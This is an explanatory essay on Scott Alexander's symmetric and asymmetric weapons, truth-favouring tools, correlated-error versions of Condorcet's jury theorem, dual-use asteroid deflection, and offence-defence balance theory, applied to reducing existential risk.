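# Symmetric and asymmetric weapons as a guide to reducing existential risk

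## Three things people mean by an asymmetric weapon

A symmetric weapon is a tool that helps each side in a conflict equally, while an asymmetric weapon helps one side more than the other. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander introduced both terms in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), while discussing how to argue with political opponents. People who try to reduce existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its future) have since adopted the distinction. They use it, along with the older idea of an offence-defence balance, to decide which projects deserve their effort and which technologies the world should get sooner.

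A gun, unlike a replicated experiment, works equally well whether or not its user is in the right. If two factions are fighting over a town, the faction with the worse claim can buy the same rifles, and its bullets do the same damage.

Replicating an experiment means running it again, usually with different people in charge, to see whether the result recurs. Suppose two researchers each announce an effect, and only one of the effects is real. By common convention, a well-designed study has about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and about a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent one. Either researcher can order a replication, but it is much more likely to support the one who is right.

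Alexander's essay describes a real case in which Nyhan and Reifler reported a "backfire effect", where correcting people's misconceptions strengthened those misconceptions. Porter and Wood tried to replicate the finding and got the opposite result. The four of them then designed a bigger study together, which found that in most cases fact-checking did not backfire. Nyhan and Reifler had the same access to the method as their critics, and the results still went against their original finding.

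One way to classify a tool is to imagine handing it to the other side. If the other side would gain as much from it as yours would, the tool is symmetric. If one side would gain more, the tool is asymmetric and favours that side.

"Weapon" here is a metaphor for a tool, which can be a skill or an institution as well as a technology. Dan of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, applied the idea to personal habits in a comment on Alexander's essay. A trick for working faster speeds up a foolish project as much as a sensible one, whereas a good reasoning technique helps a person get more done when doing more is a good idea.

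Issa Rice's wiki page *Asymmetric institution* defines the term as an institution that gives people influence according to some property they have. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, gains influence by applying strict criteria, and those criteria stop it from promoting whatever charity it likes. The page lists the crowdfunding site Kickstarter as symmetric because it can raise money for a bad idea as easily as for a good one.

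### Right, defending, or something else

People talk past each other about which side an asymmetric weapon has to favor. In a later essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander defined an asymmetric weapon as one that works better for the good guys than for the bad guys. The entry *Asymmetric Weapons* on the forum LessWrong defines it more loosely, as a tool that is inherently more powerful for one side than for another. By that definition, a tool that reliably helps villains also counts.

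Alexander had in mind truth-favouring tools, which help people more when their claims are correct. Replication is one example. Betting is another, because a person who keeps betting on false beliefs loses money.

Being correct and being good are different things, though, and the phrase "good guys" runs them together. Alexander's 2017 essay mentions tobacco companies that paid for accurate research into the causes of disease other than smoking, so that public attention would settle there. Replication would have vindicated that research. The tool would have done exactly what a truth-favouring tool does, and the companies would have been glad of it. (One can reply that the whole truth, smoking included, still hurt them. That is probably right, but it is a claim about the long run and about what people bother to investigate.)

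Other writers mean defence-favouring tools, which help those preventing a harm more than those causing it, regardless of who has the better argument. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on computer security, uses "asymmetry" in this sense, to mean an advantage that AI developers could create for defenders by giving them access to AI capabilities that attackers lack.

A fortress shows the difference between these two meanings. Thick walls let a small garrison hold off a much larger army, so they strongly favour the defender. They protect a tyrant who has starved the surrounding countryside as well as they protect villagers hiding from raiders. The tyrant counts as the defender because he is preventing harm to himself in the siege, however he has behaved otherwise. If the besiegers' cause is just, the walls work against the side that is right.

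An honest exposé is the reverse case. A reporter publishes genuine bank records showing that a minister took bribes. Other people check the records and confirm them, whereas checks would probably have exposed forgeries, so checkable publication favours the truth. Publishing the records is also an attack, because the reporter is trying to end the minister's career and the minister is defending it with denials and lawyers. Making every reputation harder to damage would strengthen defenders, but it would also make corrupt ministers safer.

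Tools can also favour a side with some other trait. Television advertising favours whoever has money. A lawsuit that lasts for years favours the party that can keep paying, whether or not its case has merit. LessWrong's entry cites a warning from Davis Kingsley, a contributor to the forum, that a strategy can be asymmetric in favour of the bad guys.

Whether a weapon is symmetric depends on which two sides are being compared, so even a gun can be asymmetric. Alexander calls violence symmetric but also says that it gives an advantage to whoever is "more ruthless and power-hungry". These statements are consistent because they compare different sides. A gun doesn't favour people who are right over people who are wrong, but it does favour the ruthless over the squeamish. It also favours a frail man over a strong one, who would have won a fistfight.

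The researcher Carl Shulman avoids this ambiguity by saying which side the tools favor. In a comment on Aird and Shovelain's *Improving the Future by Influencing Actors' Benevolence, Intelligence, and Power* (2020), he recommends "asymmetric tools favoring correct views". The phrase is clumsier than "asymmetric weapons", but it can't be misread as referring to fortresses.

"Asymmetric warfare" means conflict between unequal forces in which the weaker one typically avoids the enemy's strengths and attacks its weaknesses. This is a different idea, and the weaker force may well fight with symmetric tools. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the example of low-cost drones in Ukraine, whose initial advantage eroded once both sides had adopted them.

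### Who else can use the result

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated "endurable" disasters, which may be enormous but leave survivors able to recover or cope, from "terminal" ones, which do not. A war that killed a billion people would be endurable if civilisation eventually rebuilt itself. LessWrong's entry *existential risk* also lists permanent global totalitarianism as a terminal outcome, so the tyrant in his fortress can be an existential risk if his rule is global and permanent.

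A technology is dual-use if people can use it both to protect and to harm. The term originally had a narrower meaning. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s to point out that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had civilian uses. According to *Limits of Dual Use*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the meaning shifted towards a contrast between benign and malign use after 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently created a pox virus that was 100% lethal.

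The wider meaning suits existential risk better, since a catastrophe can happen without military involvement. In *Concept of Dual Use*, Seumas Miller (2018) prefers a definition on which the harm either involves weapons or is very large, because some dangerous research, such as experiments that give a virus new abilities, need not have a military purpose or produce a weapon.

Asteroid defence, which seems purely protective, shows why this matters to someone choosing a project. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that building a deflection system ahead of time could make the world less safe, because whoever can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push one onto it.

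Sagan and Ostro base their argument on the rarity of the natural threat. They estimate that impacts big enough to disrupt civilisation happen every few hundred thousand years, and they put the odds against discovering such an object during the 21st century at 5,000 to 1. A perfect deflection system would remove that chance of roughly 1 in 5,000, but it would add some chance that a government, or a fanatic with access to the controls, steers a harmless asteroid into the Earth. If the damage is similar either way, the system reduces total risk only when the added chance is below 1 in 5,000 per century, or less than one misuse in half a million years. Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the natural one, and they mentioned Hitler and Stalin.

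They proposed searching for asteroids now and building a defence later. A $300 million telescope survey could find more than 95% of the asteroids at least a kilometre across within 30 years, and since a dangerous one would probably give decades of warning, waiting to build would add almost no risk. (Comets on very long orbits would give only months of warning, but they thought a defence against those unaffordable anyway.) They recommended the survey even though, by their own numbers, it could also help an attacker. Among the 100 or so large Earth-crossing asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough for anyone to steer it into the Earth. With nearly all of the estimated 2,000 catalogued, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one.

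Thirty years later the charity Founders Pledge (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, replied that the danger is smaller. ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.) A defender can send the asteroid anywhere except the Earth, which leaves nearly all of the available space. An attacker has to hit the Earth, and probably one country on it. The asteroid then takes months to arrive, which gives a defender with deflection technology time to push it away again. So deflection favours defence even though it is dual-use, and knowing that a technology is dual-use isn't enough to tell which side it favours. Sagan and Ostro had conceded that aiming at the Earth is harder, but denied that it is harder by orders of magnitude.

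Founders Pledge seems to have the better argument on the geometry. But geometry alone can't settle the matter, because 1 in 5,000 per century is so low a threshold that even a tool that strongly favours defence might not meet it. The reply is more persuasive on motive. States with nuclear arsenals gain little from a weapon that takes months to land, and anyone who wants to kill indiscriminately has cheaper means, such as contagious biological weapons. The relevant quantity is how much a deflection system adds to what such people could already do, and if the argument about motive is right, it adds little.

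The same question arises in software security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting flaws in software may also help attackers find and exploit them. This field has no obvious counterpart to the Earth's small size as a target, and *Asymmetry by Design* judges that offensive and defensive capabilities of this kind often have similar value for both sides.

People can release most inventions, see who benefits, and then pass a law or issue a patch if the results are bad. Human extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, so people who work on existential risk try to work out beforehand who else might use an invention. Aird and Shovelain describe a threshold of good intentions and good judgement below which giving a person or institution more power makes the long-term future worse. The exact threshold is unknown, but they think terrorists clearly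 fall below it, and that helping them understand biotechnology would be harmful.

The people running a project can rarely choose who uses its results. A reader who commented on their article suggested asking how easily a malevolent person could use a project's results compared with a benevolent one, and how likely the results are to pass from the benevolent person to the malevolent one. The answers can differ greatly between two dual-use projects. Asteroid deflection of the kind Sagan and Ostro discussed requires heavy rockets and nuclear explosives, which few governments currently have. A reader with a laboratory could use a published recipe for a pathogen, and nobody can take the recipe back.

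## Tools that work better for the side that is right

Scott Alexander wrote *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* in reply to two writers who doubted that facts and logic were enough to persuade people. The journalist Tim Harford wanted engaging documentaries, and Nathan Robinson, a writer on the American left, wanted rhetoric and emotional appeals. Alexander objected that opponents can use these methods too. A health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. If both hire good film-makers, he expects the films to be equally convincing whatever the facts are. He says the same about violence and about emotional appeals, which worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler.

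He also sees no reason why good people should be consistently better at any of this. The American left sometimes has a speaker like Obama, and the right sometimes has one like Reagan. Over many contests, he expects each side to win about half the time, which he calls winning "by coincidence".

He argues that logical debate is different. When people are charitable, intelligent and wise, those who are right can offer stronger evidence and more compelling moral principles, because logic done properly "can only prove things that are true". However, a valid argument from a false premise can have a false conclusion. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, he called asymmetric weapons the only way to make sustained moral progress other than by coincidence.

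Good causes may also win fights, because they can attract more supporters and field bigger armies. Alexander accepts that antifascists could probably beat fascists in a fight today. But they outnumber fascists because people had already rejected fascism on its merits, so the fight would only reflect an advantage that persuasion had created.

He doesn't want anyone to give up symmetric tools, because the other side will use them and whoever refuses to will be at a disadvantage. If he came across Stalin and happened to have a gun, he would shoot, even though it would be luck that he had the gun and Stalin didn't. But he doesn't think such luck is a long-term solution.

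This last step is weaker than the others, because a lucky win can last. The two sides in the American Civil War fought with much the same weapons, and the Union's victory ended legal slavery in the United States for good. Alexander could reply that decades of argument had turned many northerners against slavery beforehand. That surely helped the Union win, but the North also had more people and factories, for reasons that had little to do with abolitionist arguments. His conclusion holds best where the same contest recurs and each result can be reversed, as in elections.

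### What counts as a real debate

Alexander sets five minimum conditions for a debate that could be productive:

- Two people with opposing views are talking or writing to each other, and each is listening.
- Both chose to be there and hope to get something useful out of it.
- They respect each other, and each accepts that the other might turn out to be right.
- No audience is cheering for quick put-downs, and they can look up simple facts.
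- They agree on what they are debating and stick to it.

He thinks almost no debate met this standard during the 2016 US presidential election, so nobody can say that debate failed. His evidence is the comments on a post on his own blog that argued against voting for Trump. Several Trump supporters commented that the post had moved them somewhat, though not enough to change their vote. Two readers who leaned towards Clinton said the pro-Trump replies had come uncomfortably close to convincing them.

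This is some evidence that argument changes people's views, but much weaker evidence that it moves them towards the truth, since readers moved in both directions. People who read long political essays for fun are also unusual, so the result may not hold for others.

Alexander's comparison with psychotherapy, which he practises, is more helpful. Suppose a patient believes that everyone hates her. She and her therapist might agree that she will ask her boyfriend whether he hates her, and she predicts his answer beforehand. Usually the evidence gradually weakens her belief. Very occasionally, Alexander realises after some weeks that people really do hate the patient, and he switches to helping her improve her social skills or find better friends. The method can therefore show that the therapist was wrong, and it relies on a check outside the conversation, which most political arguments lack.

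Therapy and friendly debate reach few people, so he suggests a version for the press. The journalists German Lopez and Robert VerBruggen had criticised each other's use of gun statistics in separate articles. They could instead have written one article together, containing only what both approved, and published it on both their sites.

Alexander uses a parable to explain why the side that is wrong might agree to use such tools. A psychiatrist called Sally has a patient who believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. He is an important politician, so if she tries to commit him, he might be able to have her committed instead. She proposes that they both take the same medication. He agrees because he thinks it will cure her, and he recovers. Alexander adds that half the time, Sally is the one who recovers.

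People who sincerely believe something expect a fair test to vindicate them, so they will help build one. The parable doesn't apply to people who know they are lying. A tobacco company that has privately concluded that cigarettes cause cancer has a strong reason to refuse the pill or swap it for another.

### How a small advantage adds up

Alexander admits that debate wins over far fewer people per hour of work than rhetoric does, but he thinks it is worthwhile because small advantages matter and grow. In 2017 he wrote that convincing 2% of people would have flipped three of the previous four US presidential elections.

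A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that the side that is right wins each contest with probability 0.52, and that the contests are independent. It wins a majority of 101 contests about 66% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 90% of the time. The chance rises because the side's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. In 101 contests, it wins 52.5 on average and needs 51, but luck typically shifts the total by about 5 in either direction. In 1,001 contests, it wins 520.5 on average and needs 501, and luck typically shifts the total by about 16.

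The French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called his jury theorem in 1785. It states that if voters are each more likely than not to be correct, with equal and independent chances, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, and its reliability approaches certainty. Alexander reasons similarly when he compares the search for truth to taking a delicate measurement in a hurricane. One person's reading is nearly useless, but a thousand trustworthy people in different parts of the storm can average their readings to get a better one.

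The weak point is the assumption that voters err independently. Voters read the same newspapers, learn the same concepts at school and hear the same witnesses, so a misleading shared source misleads many of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their errors remain correlated because they have common causes.

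To include this in the model, suppose there is a 60% chance that the sources everyone relies on are good, in which case the right side wins each contest with probability 0.6. Otherwise the sources are misleading, and it wins each with probability 0.4. Its chance of winning any single contest is still 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Over a long series, however, the right side almost always wins a majority if the sources are good and almost never does if they are misleading, so its chance of winning the majority levels off at about 60% as the series gets longer.

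It can also get worse. Suppose that the sources are good with probability only 0.4, but that the right side then wins 70% of contests, while it wins 40% when the sources are misleading. That also averages out to 0.52 per contest. In this case a longer series hurts the right side:

| | 1 contest | 101 contests | 1,001 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contests | 52% | 66% | 90% |
| Shared sources, probably good | 52% | 60% | 60% |
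| Shared sources, probably misleading | 52% | 41% | 40% |

These figures are illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones, though experiments on AI persuasion offer one way to estimate how much being right helps in an argument. The figures are consistent with a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann proved in 2013. In their version, the reliability of a very large group approaches the probability that the shared facts point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the group can't be more reliable than its shared facts allow.

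This creates a difficulty for Alexander, who wants people both to debate one another and to average their independent readings. Debate gives each person more evidence, but it also spreads the same sources through the group, so people's errors become more alike. If the sources are good, the extra evidence makes up for this. But if a source that everyone trusts contains an error, a group that debates a lot might all adopt it, and averaging their opinions afterwards won't help. So his argument supports work on the quality and variety of evidence at least as much as it supports more debate.

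Compounding also depends on the right side being able to survive its losses. With a 0.52 chance of winning each contest, it still loses about 480 of the 1,001. If any one loss meant human extinction, the right side would have to win every time, and its chance of winning even ten independent contests in a row would be about 1 in 700. A modest advantage in argument is much more useful for slowly improving a society's beliefs than for surviving a series of emergencies.

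### Advantages unrelated to the truth

Davis Kingsley's LessWrong post *Asymmetric Weapons Aren't Always on Your Side* (2019) warns that asymmetric strategies don't always favour the side that is right. Shouting people down favours the loud, slow procedures favour people with plenty of free time, and rules against showing emotion favour people who keep their composure easily. Moving a conflict to where you are strong is a basic principle of strategy, and people may do so without realising it. Kingsley therefore expects methods that favour error or fashion to have at least as many promoters as methods that favour the truth.

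Alexander's conditions for debate are open to this objection. An hour of calm conversation in a quiet café suits people who are articulate, patient and have the time. How much this matters depends on whether those people are mostly on one side. Suppose that being right adds 2 percentage points to the chance of winning and being the better speaker adds 10. If good speakers are equally common on both sides, their advantage cancels out over many contests and the right side still wins 52% of them. If the wrong side can afford to hire all the best speakers, the right side wins only 42% and will almost never win a majority of 1,001 contests. Advantages unrelated to being right are therefore harmless unless they consistently help one side, and Kingsley argues that people work to make them do so.

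Kingsley's most disputed claim was that violence is asymmetric in a bad direction because fascists are better at it. Readers pointed out that the fascists lost the Second World War. Kingsley had already answered that it took a war of unprecedented scale to unite people against them, after they had gained much ground. Another reader agreed with Kingsley, adding that the fascists lost only to American industry and Soviet manpower.

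The best reply was that decent societies tend to be better at producing both industry and manpower, because building factories takes a lot of productive cooperation, and filling an army without being overthrown by it takes enough loyalty. Someone answered that American industrial strength had also depended on land taken from Native Americans by force. The Soviet Union fits the reply even less well, since Stalin raised an enormous army. War therefore seems to favour large, well-organised societies, which are perhaps somewhat better on average. Kingsley's claim looks too strong, but winning wars is only loosely connected to being right.

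Another reader argued that people have conquered most of the world several times, so if violence favoured the bad, little goodness would be left by now. This argument is less convincing, because the grandchildren of conquerors can come to reject cruelty for reasons unrelated to who won.

The readers also discussed women who use pepper spray on men who catcall them. One worried that if violence became an acceptable response, physically stronger people would gain the most. Another replied that societies suppress this sort of violence with better organised violence, through police and wide agreement about whom they may use force against, and that this mostly protects the weak. Both can be right, because the rules around a tool can decide whom it helps. A fistfight favours the strong, while a police force under good laws can favour their victims.

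### When more reasoning makes things worse

Two years after recommending reason as an asymmetric weapon, Alexander asked whether it sometimes favors the side that is wrong. Unlimited intelligence, evidence and time might lead people to the truth, but a little more thinking doesn't necessarily bring them a little closer.

He gives his own views on the minimum wage as an example. At fifteen he thought it obviously helped the poor, because it gave them money. At twenty he had learned some economics and thought it obviously hurt them by destroying jobs. At twenty-five he had read studies that found no job losses, and he changed his mind again. By thirty he was "hopelessly confused". He knew of an analysis of 64 studies that found no harm, a review of over 100 that found serious harm, and two surveys of economists that had large majorities on opposite sides.

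This can happen whenever the easy arguments mostly favour one answer and the difficult ones favour the other. Suppose three simple arguments support a bad policy, five complicated ones count against it, and all eight are equally strong. Someone who learns them in order of difficulty starts with no opinion, is firmly wrong after three, and is right only after the seventh. If most of the public stops at three, more public debate will lead more people to the wrong answer. Adding voters won't help, because they will all be wrong for the same reasons.

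Some of his examples involve reasons that people can't put into words. He hates making phone calls and can't explain why. His parents used to argue him into making them, reasonably and without bullying, and this made his life worse. Many autistic people "stim", or make repetitive movements such as flapping their hands. A psychiatrist can easily get a patient to agree that stimming does more harm than good, but the patient then avoids the psychiatrist and goes on stimming. In these cases one person has a good reason but can't state it, so the person who can state theirs wins the argument.

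In other cases the reasons are clear but take too long to explain. Alexander thinks members of Congress and other top US officials should earn about $1 million a year, which would cost each American around $2. If higher pay attracted people who made even slightly better decisions about trillions of dollars, it would pay for itself many times over. He expects he would lose this argument on Twitter or daytime television to anyone who mentioned starving single mothers. Only 9% of Americans favour a raise. He suspects Congress keeps even its current salary partly because the subject rarely comes up.

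Alexander's largest example is British socialism around 1900, when, he writes, the more social science and economics a British person knew, the more likely they were to be a socialist. The best arguments against central planning, from the economists Hayek and von Mises, would not appear for decades. Many ordinary people opposed socialism out of loyalty to king, country or God, and he thinks they turned out to be right, whether by luck or because their traditions contained some wisdom that nobody could put into words.

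This example is less clear than he makes it. He treats socialism and communism as the same thing, but the socialist leader he quotes, Edward Pease, also wanted protection against sickness, old age and bereavement. Capitalist countries now provide much of this, so the intellectuals were arguably ahead of the public on this point. Still, the example shows that a whole educated class can lack the same evidence, and that adding more members of that class wouldn't have supplied it.

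A reader quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* described an experiment that fits Alexander's worry. People took turns improving a simple physical device, and it got better from one "generation" to the next whether or not they had studied physics or engineering. Letting people leave their successors a short note about why some designs worked either made no difference or made things worse, because the notes narrowed what the next person tried.

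Alexander still thinks people should use reason to try to improve on old customs, with some precautions. He points out that questioning traditions is itself a tradition, about five hundred years old, with a very good record. He recommends understanding a tradition before dropping it, testing changes on a small scale first, and leaving harmless oddities alone even if nobody can justify them. He would also like less competitive pressure on new ideas. For example, the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun explained less than its rival for a while and needed time to improve.

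These are sensible precautions, but the 2019 essay weakens Alexander's 2017 argument more than its mild ending suggests. He had accepted that ideal conditions for debate might never occur, and relied on the hope that slightly better debate would give slightly better results. If accuracy can fall before it rises as debate improves, that hope needs evidence for each topic. A replicated experiment or a settled bet is safer than a debate because its result depends on something outside the argument.

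### Correct beliefs and good aims

Alexander means his argument to cover values as well as facts. He describes the case against fascism as folk logic: fascists kill people, killing people is wrong, so fascism is wrong. Anyone can check whether fascists kill people. But can people be correct that killing is wrong, in a way that would help them win a debate?

The jury theorems require only that a question have a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether moral questions have such answers, but also that the answers needn't exist independently of people. A moral standard that a society had already constructed would be enough. In politics, the bigger obstacle is often that people are answering different questions. One voter may be choosing the candidate who would do most for the public good, and another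 the candidate who would best satisfy what citizens want, so they could vote differently without either making a mistake.

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes judging whether a moral change was progress by looking at how it came about, which avoids first assuming that one's own values are correct. If people changed their norms by correcting biases, or by trying out a new way of living and seeing how it went, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She illustrates both with the abolition of slavery. In the summary of her view given by the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), settling the question of slavery took many years, many kinds of people, and action as well as talk. If she is right, Alexander's emphasis on debate is too narrow, but his broader claim still holds, because experiments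 in living can also favour better norms over worse ones.

Another worry is that political opponents may understand each other but want different things. In *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Alexander calls this view conflict theory and contrasts it with mistake theory, the view that people disagree because some of them have reasoned badly. If the rich oppose a tax because they correctly believe it would cost them money, teaching them economics won't change their minds.

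*Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* (Astral Codex Ten) argues against the simple form of conflict theory. In 2017 the US government capped a tax deduction, which by the post's estimate cost well-paid professionals in high-tax states about 5% of their salary. These people have a lot of influence over the media, yet they hardly protested. Vaccines caused far more anger, even though parents on both sides want healthy children, so one side must be badly mistaken about the facts. The post suggests that people mostly adopt the political positions that make them feel good about themselves, and that strong evidence can sometimes overcome this.

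That is encouraging for truth-favouring tools, at least on subjects like vaccines. But he also lists wanting to humiliate one's opponents as a motive, and studies can't refute that because it is an aim. He also suggests flattering people, for instance by giving the rich medals for creating jobs in exchange for slightly higher taxes. Flattery might work, but the other side can use it too.

Existential risk depends less on what most people want than on what a few dangerous people want. Someone who hopes to start a deadly pandemic may have no false beliefs about biology, and replicated experiments would help them choose a method that works. Tools that favour Carl Shulman's "correct views" could protect against such a person only if those views included views about what is worth doing. Even then, the person would have to be willing to listen, and they can do the damage without winning a debate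 or a vote.

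## Tools that work better for defenders than for attackers

Some people will never change their minds, but others may still be able to stop them, and tools that favour defence make that easier. The idea comes from scholars of war, who call the relative difficulty of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. They wanted to know why states that would all prefer peace sometimes arm against one another and fight.

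The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), and later writers still build on his explanation. No authority above states can enforce their promises, and even a peaceful government can't bind its successors, so each state looks after its own safety.

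A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such an option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, complained that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany built its fleet against them, but that they often overlooked how much harm their own fleet could do.

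### Who has the advantage

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends heavily on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether people can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when destroying the enemy's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. Jervis asks how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces that could attack, and whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

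The cost of offsetting a rival's military spending affects whether an arms race dies down. Suppose each of two states can restore its safety by spending 50 cents for every dollar the other adds. If one adds $100 million, its rival adds $50 million, the first adds another $25 million, and so on. Together they never add more than $200 million. If each has to spend $1.20 per dollar instead, the replies grow to $120 million, $144 million and $173 million, and the race continues until one state gives up, runs out of money or attacks.

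In 1914 European leaders expected attack to succeed, because Bismarck's wars had been quick, with fairly limited losses. Each side thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, so waiting looked dangerous. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. If the leaders had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. War might have broken out anyway, but they wouldn't have hurried into it for fear of moving second.

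### Telling defensive arms from offensive ones

If a state can buy arms that are useful only for defence, it can protect itself without threatening anyone. Peaceful states can then recognise one another by what they buy, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts buying arms that could be used to attack.

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. He said a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that many weapons are hard to classify, but thinks some are not. Forts and fixed guns can keep an enemy out but can't occupy its land. Russia's railways had a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder to supply an invasion in either direction. By contrast, weapons that depend on surprise are almost always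 offensive. Weapons that are especially good at breaking through fortifications also help an attacker greatly, and most governments at the talks agreed that these included heavy tanks.

Jervis also considers who would want a weapon if the other side didn't have it. Germany would have needed tanks whatever France had, because nothing else gave it a chance of breaking through the French lines, while France would have needed them only if Germany had them. A weapon that favours attackers can still be useful to defenders. French tanks, for example, could have stopped the German advance in 1940 if the French had used them properly.

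Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive arms look alike** | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. This is the most dangerous world. | States alarm one another somewhat, but all of them can be fairly safe with modest forces. |
| **People can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and get warning of an attack, but aggression may still pay. | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy. This is the safest world. |

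Jervis thinks most periods of history have been closest to the world in which offensive and defensive weapons look alike but defence has the advantage. Europe before 1914 behaved much as if it were in the most dangerous world, but he thinks it would have been in the safest if its leaders had understood the technology they already had. Either outcome was possible with much the same guns, depending on what people believed about them.

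### The balance as a ratio of costs

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Suppose a defender has forces that cost $10 billion, and an attacker would need $30 billion to beat them, so the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 3. If the defender swaps some of its older weapons for anti-tank missiles of the same total cost, and the attacker now needs $40 billion, the ratio rises to 4 and the balance has moved towards defence.

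The prices of single weapons aren't enough to determine this ratio. Jervis mentions anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles that cost $20,000 each in the 1970s, when a tank cost about $500,000, so a defender could buy about 25 missiles for the price of one tank. Early analyses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that such missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis gives no firm verdict.

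The ratio is meaningful only if several other things stay the same. An attacker with $50 billion would win even at a ratio of 4, simply because it was rich. If the defending generals put half their forces in the wrong place, the attacker might need only $15 billion, and the ratio would drop to 1.5 without any change in weapons. A fair comparison therefore assumes that both sides use their forces about equally well. It also has to specify the terrain and the goal, since seizing a border village is cheaper than conquering a country, as well as the level of spending, because the ratio can change as both sides invest more.

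When judging a tool, it is just as important to specify who has it. Suppose the ratio is 3 when neither side has radios. If only the defender gets them, the amount the attacker needs rises to $36 billion. Radios then appear to favour defence, but this comparison shows only that having radios is better than not having them. If both sides get radios and the attacker can then coordinate a breakthrough with $27 billion, radios favour attack.

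### Can anyone measure it?

In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy complained that writers used the term "offence-defence balance" for different things, including the ease of conquering territory, the relative cost of attack and defence, and the incentive to strike first. A claim about the balance may therefore be true under one of these definitions and false under another.

Nuclear weapons can favour defence or attack, depending on the kind of attack. They favour defence when one nuclear power tries to conquer another, because the victim could destroy the conqueror in return, but they favour attack when a government tries to protect its cities from missiles. Whether they reward striking first depends on how vulnerable the missiles are before launch.

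Glaser and Kaufmann answer Levy by choosing one meaning of the offense-defense balance. However, their definition concerns taking territory, which someone who releases a dangerous virus isn't trying to do. For existential risk, the relevant cost is what an attacker would have to spend to cause the catastrophe.

Keir Lieber attacked the theory on historical grounds. Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examines railways, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons, and disputes the common view that some inventions favour attack while others favour defence. A British army memo from 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows why railways are hard to classify. Its author reckoned that a British line to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, would give Britain a defensive advantage, while a Russian line there would give Russia an offensive one. If both countries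 built lines, they would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. (The author never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.)

Lieber later made the argument into a book, *War and the Engineers*, and a reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* thought he mostly succeeded in undermining the idea that new technology can alter the fundamentals of political competition. That idea covers more than the offence-defence balance, though. Politics may explain why a government wants a war even if weapons affect whether it expects to win.

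In defense of the theory, Glaser and Kaufmann maintain that analysts can measure the balance. Military planners do estimate how large a force a particular attack would need, although the planners of 1914 got this badly wrong. Analysts can also classify a weapon that both sides use by asking Jervis's question about who would want tanks if the other side had none, which partly answers Lieber's objection.

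Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. He counts social and diplomatic conditions, as well as weapons and geography, as part of the balance between attack and defence. He also thinks people have imagined that attack had the advantage more often than it did, which fits 1914 well. Both points make the theory less useful for choosing what to build. If alliances and popular loyalty are part of the balance, a new weapon may barely change it, and if beliefs start wars, a better defence won't prevent one until leaders notice that it works.

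The sharpest criticism here comes from research on cyber conflict, where most scholars and policymakers say that attack has the advantage. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, calls this generalisation misguided because the balance depends on the skills and technologies of particular organisations. She defines the balance between two opponents by comparing the value of attacking minus its cost with the value of defending minus its cost.

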